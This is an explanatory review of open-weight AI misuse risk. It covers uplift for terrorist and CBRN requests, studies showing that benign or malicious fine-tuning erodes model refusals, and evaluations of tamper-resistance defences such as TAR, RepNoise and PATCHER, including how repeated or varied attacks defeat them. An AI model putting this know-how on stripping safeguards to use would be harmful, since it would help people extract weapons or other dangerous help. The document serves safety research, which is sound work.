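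A sensible model would therefore treat an admission of harmful intent very differently from a request with no stated purpose, but an unverified claim to be a researcher should change little. The rise from 17% to 42% combines the two steps, so it does not show how much of the difference is a mistake. How much the stated purpose should matter also depends on the weapon. For a question about knives, it makes sense to refuse the self-declared attacker and answer nearly everyone else. The model should refuse all three versions of a request to produce a nerve agent because the possible harm is so great.

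Even a justified refusal achieves little if the person can delete the admission and ask again. A company can connect the two requests through the user's account, and a model can look for other evidence earlier in the conversation. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes a test in which Claude refused to say where to buy knives in Dublin, citing the user's earlier questions about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the map of a particular school. Claude refused to give actionable help in 49 of 72 cases. The pilot could not measure whether a model uses earlier messages in this way, because every request stood alone. An open-weight model can also draw on earlier messages, but its user can start a new conversation for each question, and no account links them.

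### Whether the information is online anyway

A common objection to tests like the pilot is that attackers could find the same information with a search engine. Hadley partly agrees, and told DW that a determined person will eventually find most of it. The relevant measure is therefore uplift, the extra help a model gives.

To estimate uplift, the team had an AI agent run web searches equivalent to each request and collect what a competent person could find in a comparable time. The team then graded how much the model's answer added. CBRN answers must also be checked for accuracy, since a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond the public information. Nine gave answers that the team judged accurate and detailed enough to act on.

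The comparison addresses the objection better than a compliance rate could, but "at least one answer" does not show how often a model gave such help. Grouping explosives with CBRN weapons also hides the most important distinction, because a model that gave one good answer about explosives counts the same as one that helped with a biological weapon. The search agent is also an imperfect substitute for a person. It could miss specialist books or private forums, which would exaggerate the uplift, or search more skilfully than a real attacker, which would understate it.

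The larger problem is that the team compared pieces of information, while uplift depends on what people manage to do with them. A controlled trial could measure uplift more directly by giving two similar groups a harmless task that needs comparable skills. One group would use a model and the web, the other only the web, and experts would compare the results.

Hadley's main reply to the objection is that a chatbot offers more than a search engine. It can adapt information to the user and answer follow-up questions, which Hadley likens to "a bomb-making coach" rather than a bomb-making manual. Small improvements and encouragements could also add up over a long conversation. This is plausible, especially for troubleshooting, but the pilot provides no direct evidence for it because each model answered only once.

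### What terrorists gain from AI

Some people doubt that even good answers would change terrorism much. Glazzard and colleagues argue that AI makes existing activities such as propaganda and research on targets more efficient without transforming them. They note that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones. The Provisional IRA, for example, used a timer that a Swiss company made to remind motorists about parking meters.

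Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, likewise object to the idea that extremists adopt new technology quickly and skilfully. They expect AI to make worst-case scenarios worse and the more probable ones only moderately worse, though small gains can compound. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW to expect more attacks involving AI, but doubted that AI alone would make them succeed.

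Hadley accepts most of the sceptics' reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion about open-weight models. A copy without safeguards is cheap and adaptable, and no company can see how it is used, all qualities that terrorists are said to prefer. The argument is stronger for small models than for the most capable ones, which need expensive hardware.

The October research found no evidence that extremist organisations were using modified models, apart from one extremist chatbot, according to Kitson. In a June analysis cited by DW, two researchers who study online extremism reported that extremists were sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. They were paying for a service that can report them, even though they could run free models unobserved. They may not know about these models, may be unable to run them or may find them worse. Any of those reasons could disappear as open models become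 easier to use.

There is more evidence of terrorists using AI in general. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI gave operational help in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. One is the November 2025 explosion in New Delhi. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. Such cases show that attackers find chatbots worth using, but not that the attacks would have failed without them.

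The sceptics' historical argument is weaker for CBRN weapons. Past groups failed without a tool that could answer technical questions and help fix mistakes, so their failures are a poor guide to what a group with one could do. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Such an attack may still be unlikely, and a model cannot supply laboratory skill or materials. But terrorists attempt these attacks so rarely that a lack of known cases is weak evidence that open models would not help them.

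## What further fine-tuning does to refusals

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that benign fine-tuning, such as training a model to summarise conversations or answer patients' questions, can weaken its refusals.

### The 2023 experiment

*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit. They tested both models on these instructions before and after fine-tuning them on public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. GPT-4 scored each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that scored 5, the most harmful.

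| Model | Ordinary training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions, set A | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions, set B | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | General instructions, set A | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | General instructions, set B | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Instructions about images | 0% | 18.8% |

(The starting rates differ because each collection comes with its own system message, which the researchers also used in the test.)

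All five rates rose, although the fine-tuned models still avoided the worst score on most requests. The paper also showed that deliberately fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals can remove them much more thoroughly.

Qi and colleagues give an example of how such a loss could go unnoticed. A company fine-tunes a model to tutor high school students and trusts the original developer's safety training. The company would test whether the model teaches well, but might not think to test whether it still refuses harmful requests unrelated to school.

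### Later results

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are old models, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models on general instructions on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Compliance with the 440 unsafe instructions in SORRY-Bench rose substantially in every case. It is unclear how well the models refused before this fine-tuning, because the paper describes both as already trained to follow instructions but gives the names and links of versions without that training.

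The largest study so far, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), does not have this problem. It covers 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the main comparison of seven models, compliance rose by at least that much in 54 of 63 runs that used general instructions, but in only 3 of 42 that used maths problems or medical exam questions. Those three runs all trained the same model on maths.

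Fine-tuning on medical conversations can weaken refusals more than fine-tuning on medical exam questions. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small clinical assistant trained on consultations between patients and doctors. The training lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a test of medical knowledge alone would not have revealed the problem.

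Fine-tuning does not always weaken a model's safeguards. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. One family, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its counterparts, while three others were less safe. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model complied with fewer harmful requests than before. They infer that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service.

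### Variation between runs

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data does not produce the same result, because training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples. A number called the random seed controls this chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, runs that differed only in their seed produced models that complied with 73% and 82% of the unsafe instructions. Part of that gap may come from the test, because a model that chooses its words partly at random can refuse a request once and comply the next time, as one fine-tuned model did with a request for abuse aimed at Asian students.

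Cao and colleagues trained three copies for each of 40 combinations of model and data. Compliance typically differed by 5 percentage points among the three copies, and in one case by 26. In four combinations, only some copies crossed the 10-point threshold for weakened refusals, so a researcher who trained just one copy could have reported either result.

This makes many comparisons between defences unreliable. Suppose a team fine-tunes one copy of a model with a new safeguard and another without it, and the copies comply with 73% and 82% of harmful requests respectively. The safeguard appears to have prevented about 40 harmful answers out of 440, but Fraser and colleagues saw the same gap between two runs with no safeguard.

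Averaging several runs gives a more reliable result. If single runs typically fall about 4 points from their average, the average of five runs is typically off by about 4/√5, or 1.8 points. That is precise enough to detect a large effect, but a difference of 2 or 3 points between two such averages could still be chance. Repeating every run also takes more compute, so researchers often train only one copy. Rankings of models or defences often depend on differences of a few points, unlike the general finding that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, where many of the increases are 20 points or more.

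### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give the best-known explanation for why refusals are fragile. They argue that post-training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response and leaves the model's knowledge, and its ability to use it, largely unchanged.

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer made up of the tokens h₁, h₂ and so on, in response to a request x, is

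p(h₁, h₂, … | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it starts the answer multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has started. Training can make the result tiny by reducing only the first probability. The model then refuses reliably in ordinary tests, but training has done little to stop it from giving the harmful answer if its response begins with something other than a refusal.

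Three findings suggest that this is what happens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96% of harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When the researchers started the base model's responses with the opening words of a refusal, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model has had no safety training, but it had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining a request seldom go on to fulfil it. Finally, the base and safety-trained models' predictions for harmful answers differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

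The usual training methods make this shortcut easy to learn. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, rather than partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so the grader has almost nothing to penalise there. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that standard preference training still had some effect deeper into a response, but that a staged version made the effect 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens. Shallow refusals therefore seem to result from how developers usually train models, rather than from a limit on what models can learn.

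### How a small shift becomes a large loss

A high refusal rate can still be easy to reduce. If p is the probability of refusal, its log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), and equal changes in log-odds can produce very different changes in p. A model that opens with a refusal 98% of the time has log-odds of log(0.98 / 0.02), or about 3.9. If fine-tuning lowers this by 2, the model still refuses about 87% of the time, a drop of 11 percentage points. Lowering it by another 2 reduces the rate to about 47%, a further drop of 40 points.

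A model that starts at 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9, and the same shift of 4 leaves it refusing about 95% of the time. On a test of 330 harmful requests, the two original models would differ by only about six refusals, yet after identical shifts one would refuse about twice as often as the other. A high score at release is therefore weak evidence of how much fine-tuning a model's refusals can withstand. Requests also differ in their starting log-odds, so fine-tuning may remove some refusals and leave others intact.

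The same arithmetic helps explain why fine-tuned models vary so much from run to run. If two runs differ by 0.5 in their log-odds of refusing, their refusal rates differ by less than 1 percentage point near 98% but by about 12 points near 50%.

### Protecting the opening

If refusals depend on the opening of a response, keeping that opening stable during fine-tuning should preserve them. Qi and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing the training objective to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original, while letting predictions for later tokens change much more freely. The table gives the share of harmful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on three ordinary tasks.

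| Task | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Opening protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Writing database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| Solving maths problems | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The protected models learned to summarise and write queries almost as well as the others, but their accuracy in maths was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% for the others. The researchers also tested one of Google's Gemma models. Ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks barely affected its refusals, so the protection had little to prevent.

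The Llama results support the shallow-refusal account more strongly than the earlier comparisons, because the researchers intervened on the opening and the refusals mostly survived. As a safeguard for open-weight models, the method has the same weakness as a filter, because anyone with the weights can leave it out.

### Forgetting

Qi and colleagues had suggested a simpler explanation in 2023. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and refusing could be one such skill. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods designed to prevent such forgetting. The most successful method stores harmful prompts with the original model's outputs, and penalises the model during fine-tuning if its outputs for those prompts change. Across three tasks and three model families, the methods left models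 less likely to comply with harmful requests than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Practising refusals during fine-tuning should strengthen them whatever weakened them, so the benefit of practice is only weak evidence that forgetting is the cause. The benefit is also limited. In the 2023 study, mixing 250 safety examples into GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data lowered its rate of the most harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1%. Both rates were still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

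"Forgetting" could mean that a fine-tuned model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it still distinguishes them but refuses less often. Refusal rates cannot show which has happened, so Cao and colleagues examined the models' internals.

Researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned copies. They took one reading at the last token of the user's request and another just before the model began its answer. For each reading, they measured the gap between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests as a percentage of the gap in the original model.

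Measured at the end of the request, the separation between harmful and harmless requests was 97% to 113% of the original in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Measured just before the answer, the median was 38% of the original in models with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those the model went on to answer had moved furthest.

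So the models still contained the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The change was in the step that turns this distinction into the first word of a refusal, which is where the shallow-refusal account would place the damage. However, a probe can detect information in a model without establishing that the model uses it. The probes were also less accurate on requests from unfamiliar collections. On those, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% before the answer, a smaller contrast but in the same direction.

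Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using different methods in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. In the worst case they tested, benign fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered from near zero to 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A few safety examples then restored refusals. Supplying a fixed refusal-style opening halved harmful answers without changing the weights, which suggests that the model had kept at least some of what it needed to refuse.

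Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity between the original and fine-tuned models, and report that the final layer has the most control over whether the model refuses. This result is less informative than it sounds because the final layer's activity largely determines the next token, so replacing that activity is close to replacing the model's choice of first word.

### Which harmless data do the damage

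These findings don't explain why some harmless data weaken refusals and other data do not. One proposal is that some examples conflict with safety training by pushing the weights in the opposite direction. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on high-conflict examples, low-conflict examples and a random selection. All three weakened refusals to a similar degree, so conflict may weaken refusals further but is not necessary to weaken them.

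Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that refusals are more fragile when the fine-tuning data resemble the data used for safety training. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers did their own refusal training on a base Llama 2 model. They used safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the later fine-tuning data, measuring similarity by the model's internal activity, and then fine-tuned the model on general instructions.

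After safety training on 5,000 examples and then fine-tuning, the model gave harmful responses 44.67% of the time if the safety examples were similar to the fine-tuning data, and 39.67% if they were dissimilar. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of 10.33 points, matches a comparison in which the researchers also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Without that mixing, the gap is 5 points, no larger than the typical difference between random seeds in Cao and colleagues' study.

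Similarity probably has some effect, because the dissimilar examples also did best with a smaller safety set and with a second harmless task. But the amount of safety data seems to matter at least as much, since training on all of the roughly 7,700 examples lowered the rate to 32.33%, below the rate for either set of 5,000.

Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in the training data but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself. Fine-tuning on these did far less damage than fine-tuning on the original answers, and with one set of questions the model became slightly safer at first. Further training alone therefore doesn't explain the loss of refusals. A model's own answers are already likely under its current weights, so the training loss is low and the weights change less than they would with new answers.

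These findings are compatible with the shallow-refusal account. Fine-tuning on general instruction data teaches a model to start answering immediately, in a style that may differ from its own, and many harmful requests are also phrased as instructions. Maths problems have less in common with harmful requests, which would explain why fine-tuning on maths usually weakens refusals less, but not why it badly weakened them in one of the models Cao and colleagues tested.

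### Child safety, cyberattacks and weapons

Few studies report how much fine-tuning weakens refusals for each kind of harmful request. Fraser et al., Cao et al. and Guo et al. each base their main conclusions on one overall rate, even though one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, divides its prompts into 44 categories. None of them reports the drop in refusals separately for child sexual exploitation, cyberattacks and weapons.

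The 2023 study by Qi and colleagues comes closest, charting the average harmfulness score for each of 11 categories, including child abuse content, malware and physical harm. In both models and with every dataset, benign fine-tuning weakened refusals most consistently for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less thoroughly, or that the difference may come from the pretraining data. The physical harm category combines weapons with subjects such as self-harm, so its scores cannot show what happened to refusals about weapons alone, or about CBRN weapons in particular.

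*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) also found a large loss for malware, but in a classifier, WildGuard. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, WildGuard's failure rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% overall and by 30 points for malware and hacking, but barely changed for the chemical and biological category. The published percentages are consistent with many categories having only 10 to 16 prompts, so the rise for malware could amount to three prompts. A classifier also does a different job from a chat model, so these results are at most weak evidence about refusals.

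An overall rate of harmful responses doesn't show how they are distributed across categories. In the 2023 study, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave the most harmful kind of response to 53 of the 330 requests (16.1%). Those 53 responses could have been spread evenly, at about five per category, or nearly all of them could have come from two categories. The difference might not matter much for a hospital chatbot or a school tutor, but a developer worried about biological weapons needs to know which it was.

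Breaking down existing results by category would help, but many categories have too few prompts to settle the question. With 30 prompts, a model that answers 5% of requests about a subject would still refuse all 30 about one time in five. Such a test could detect a collapse in refusals of weapons requests, but it could easily miss the occasional failures that matter for CBRN weapons.

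## Training methods meant to make refusals last

Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can leave out protections that work only during fine-tuning, so the developer has to build any lasting protection into the weights before release. Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods for this, but the methods have generally performed better in those researchers' own tests than in tests by others.

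### Rehearsing the attack

Adversarial training adjusts a model until it would refuse harmful requests even after someone had tampered with it, not just in its current state as in ordinary safety training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model for harm, as an attacker would, checks what the copy will do, and changes the original so that the same attack would work less well.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the best known of these methods. TAR starts with a model that already has a safeguard, such as ordinary refusal training, and then runs one training loop inside another.

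TAR's inner loop fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful data for 64 weight updates. The outer loop measures how unsafe the copy has become, discards it, and adjusts the original weights in the direction that should have kept the copy safer. It also adjusts them to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. The version for refusals repeats this process 100 times, and another version, meant to hide knowledge about weapons, repeats it 750 times.

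TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × E[ L_safe(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ × L_ability(θ)

The terms have the following meanings:

- attack(θ) is the set of weights that the simulated harmful fine-tuning produces from θ.
- L_safe is a loss that is low when the tampered copy still behaves safely. For refusals, it is the direct preference optimisation loss, with the refusal as the preferred response.
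- E is the average over the simulated attacks.
- L_ability is a loss that is low when the original, untampered model still handles harmless text well.
- λ₁ and λ₂ are positive numbers that set how much each goal counts.

Without the last term, the best solution could be to replace the weights with random numbers. Nobody could easily fine-tune the result to do harm, but nobody could use it for anything else either. The ability term is itself a sum:

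L_ability(θ) = E[ L_text(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖² ]

Here x is a piece of harmless text, L_text is the usual next-token prediction loss, h is the model's internal activity, and θ₀ is the set of weights before the rehearsals began. The squared distance penalises the model for processing harmless text differently from before, even if its predictions are still good.

Resisting tampering and preserving the model's abilities can conflict. Suppose one set of weights has a safety loss of 3 after tampering and an ability loss of 1, while another has losses of 1 and 1.4. If λ₁, which multiplies the safety loss, is 0.1 and λ₂, which multiplies the ability loss, is 1, the totals are 1.3 and 1.5, so training favours the first set, which is more capable. If both are 1, the totals are 4 and 2.4, so training favours the second set, which is more resistant to tampering.

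TAR works out which change to the tampered copy's weights would make it safer, then applies that change to the original weights. This treats the amount the attack adds to each weight as if it didn't depend on the starting weights. The method takes much less computation than tracing each original weight's influence through all 64 steps of the attack, but it is only approximately right, because different starting weights would also have changed the attack.

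The choice of safety loss also affects how well the training resists an attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to maximize the attacker's training loss on weapons knowledge, the loss spiked in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Training the tampered copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better, holding the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

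TAR made refusals only modestly more durable. After Tamirisa and colleagues tampered with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in five ways, jailbreaks from HarmBench succeeded on average 72.5% of the time against the version with ordinary refusal training and 63.9% of the time against the version with TAR. Even before tampering, TAR lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten. The researchers consider the model's abilities largely preserved because some fairly capable open models score lower, but users would have good reason to choose the version without TAR.

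The version for weapons knowledge appeared much more resistant to fine-tuning. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning, the protected model answered an average of 35.2% of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model. Random guessing would score 25%. The protection also lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

### Disrupting harmful representations

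Other methods are meant to disrupt how a model represents harmful material internally. Representation noising, or RepNoise, trains the model so that harmful questions and answers produce internal activity resembling random noise. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, pushes the activity for harmful inputs away from its original pattern. The model should then have trouble producing a coherent harmful answer, even if it starts one.

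Neither method resisted tampering well in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time against the rerouted model, more often than against the same model with ordinary refusal training. The rate for RepNoise was 74.5%, but the RepNoise model came from the older Llama 2 family, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then fine-tuned the model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The harmless examples could not have taught it those answers, so RepNoise had probably made the information harder to reach without removing it.

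### Longer rehearsals

Training a model against short simulated attacks may not protect it from longer ones. TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, while its developers' tests used 500 by default. Lengthening the simulated attacks takes a lot of computation because TAR runs new ones for every adjustment to the original weights.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a June paper from researchers at Tsinghua University and other institutions, proposes using each simulated attack many times. The method, PATCHER, fine-tunes a copy of the model for 300 steps and records δ, the total change in its weights. It then trains the original for 1,000 steps to minimise

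loss = α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

L is the ordinary supervised loss on safe responses to harmful prompts, so L(θ) is low if the model responds safely now, and L(θ + δ) is low if it would still do so after the attack. The researchers set α to 0.5 because a value of 1 sometimes made the model incoherent. They reuse each simulated attack for 1,000 steps before simulating a new one, and they repeat this cycle 15 times. Each cycle needs 300 simulated steps, compared with 300,000 if they simulated a new attack for every adjustment.

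The paper also derives a limit on how far the direction used in training can stray from the ideal one. If σ is that error relative to the ideal direction, then for small steps, approximately,

σ ≤ η × [ M₁ × T_real + M₂ × G × (T_real − T_sim) ]

T_real is the number of steps in the real attack, T_sim is the number in the simulated one, and η is the size of each step. M₁, M₂ and G are constants that depend on the shapes of the two losses. Making the simulated attack as long as the real one removes the second part of the limit. The first part still grows with the length of the real attack, so the guarantee is weaker against longer attacks even when the simulation matches their length. The derivation assumes that the real attacker uses the same data as the simulated one.

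The results suggest that this assumption matters a great deal. The table shows how often a model with 1.5 billion parameters complied with harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, after harmful fine-tuning on data from three sources (A, B and C). PATCHER's simulated attacks had used other examples from source A and none from B or C.

| Safety training | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
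| Ordinary supervised training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

The paper's headline result, a 67.5% reduction, is the fall from 56.0% to 18.2% with source A. With source C, the improvement was less than 5 percentage points, smaller than the typical variation between runs of ordinary training. PATCHER did somewhat better with source C on other sets of requests, but its advantage was much smaller than with source A. An attacker can choose the data, so the results for unfamiliar sources are the better guide to malicious use.

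TAR did much worse than ordinary training in this comparison, although it had helped a little in its developers' own tests. The two sets of tests used different models, data and settings, any of which could explain the conflicting results. Such conflicts are common because research teams usually choose their own tests.

### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH*, a common test for tamper resistance, and applied it to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR and representation rerouting. For these, the team used the weights that each defence's developers had published.

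The benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering, two benign and seven malicious. Software tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, for a total of more than 7,500 trials. For each pairing, the team reported the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a response complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is.

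A trial counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%. Without this limit, the search could choose a model that agrees to everything but is too incompetent to help. In one such case, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. The team used 560 questions, so a score near 45% can be off by about 2 points by chance, which makes the limit slightly imprecise.

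Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, so at least one kind of tampering made it give largely compliant and detailed answers while keeping most of its general ability. Worst-case scores for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The averages across the malicious kinds of tampering were almost as high, at 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker would not need to find the best method.

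Not all of these scores reflect lost refusals. Some of the 21 were base models, which had little or no refusal training to lose, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering. StrongREJECT scores also rise with detail, so a more capable model can score higher without refusing less. This seems to be why the instruction-trained Llama models scored higher after tampering than their base versions, despite similar refusal rates.

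In a smaller set of tests, larger models resisted tampering no better. After one kind of malicious tampering, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. The larger models may have scored higher because their answers were better, but there is no evidence here that size protects refusals.

#### How the defences did

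The published TAR model's worst-case StrongREJECT score was 0.12 lower than the 0.88 of undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But before any tampering it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against about 0.45 for the undefended model, partly because it often wrote out an answer without giving the letter the test required. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the answers instead, the score rose only to 0.24. A model that has lost this much ability may write less convincing harmful answers, which would lower its StrongREJECT score even if it refused no more often.

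Results from a second version of the StrongREJECT scorer were more favorable to TAR. The published TAR model averaged 0.41 under malicious tampering, against 0.76 for the undefended model. TAR showed some benefit under both scorers, but the size of that benefit depends heavily on the scorer, and it doesn't make up for the loss of general ability under either one.

The team also retrained three models with each of seven defences, using the settings the original papers recommended. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR lowered the average harmfulness score under malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79. It had no effect on the other two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Two other defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, about the level of random guessing, and still left average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70.

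CRL, a defence that builds on representation rerouting, did no better against malicious tampering than no defence, with an average score of 0.85 in both cases. Two of TamperBench's creators had helped to develop CRL, so bias against it is a less likely explanation for the result. CRL did reduce the average score after benign fine-tuning, from 0.35 to 0.26, with almost no loss of general ability.

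Defences may perform poorly because nobody has tuned them for the model being tested. To check this, Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for two defences, TAR and Booster. Booster trains a model to be less sensitive to harmful changes in its weights. They tuned both defences against a much weaker attack, with less training and very little harmful data, and then searched again for effective attacks.

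Tuning helped against the weak attack. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B both scored 0.56 without a defence, and Booster cut this to 0.07 for the Qwen model and 0.41 for the Llama model. TAR lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. But every defended model scored at least 0.82 against a full-strength attack, with or without tuning.

The weak attack reasonably simulates a company fine-tuning a model on a large collection of text without noticing a few harmful examples in it. Someone trying to remove refusals can collect as much harmful text as needed, so the attack simulates that case poorly.

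TamperBench's results concern refusals and are of little use for judging models that lack dangerous knowledge, because StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing answers are, not whether they are correct. A model that knew nothing about a dangerous subject could score highly by making up a plausible answer.

### Why published defences looked stronger

Qi, Wei and colleagues examined why two defences, RepNoise and TAR, had looked so durable. They tested the version of TAR for weapons knowledge because its developers had reported only a small benefit for refusals. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers said the defences could resist. They could usually reproduce the published numbers, but small changes to the tests gave very different results.

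One problem was that RepNoise's developers had run their tests with the random elements of training switched off, so the results could not show how much an attack's success varied by chance. Qi and colleagues switched on random ordering of the data and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range they observed, but in some tests the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

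TAR also proved less robust than its developers had reported. They had found that two attacks failed completely and a third restored biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. In five repetitions of each attack, the best run always exceeded 60%, not far below the original model's accuracy of about 70%.

Averaging across runs is the right way to estimate the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, but an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If a single run succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent runs succeeds with probability

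1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence defeats 70% of runs, an attacker who tries five times would have an 83% chance of getting past it at least once.

Averaging over different attacks can be misleading too. The original TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which applied the same basic method to the same data with different settings. Two of the 28 used a common form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, and they largely defeated the defence. The paper reported those two failures, but its main table showed only the average. If 26 attacks left a model's accuracy at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be about 28%. That would look like near-total success, although anyone who used either of the two successful attacks would recover the knowledge.

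Small differences in software and settings also affected the results. Qi and colleagues found that TAR seemed to work partly by making some fine-tuning runs unstable. Runs that stayed stable recovered most of the hidden knowledge, even when the training data had nothing to do with weapons. TAR apparently made the knowledge harder to recover under the conditions its developers tested, but did not erase it.

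The question format could also hide a model's knowledge. An early TAR model scored no better than chance on biosecurity questions in the standard test format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal conversation format and read its full answers, it got more than 45% right. A later version fixed this weakness but became too cautious about harmless biology. It also answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused, a side effect that a test of biosecurity knowledge alone would miss.

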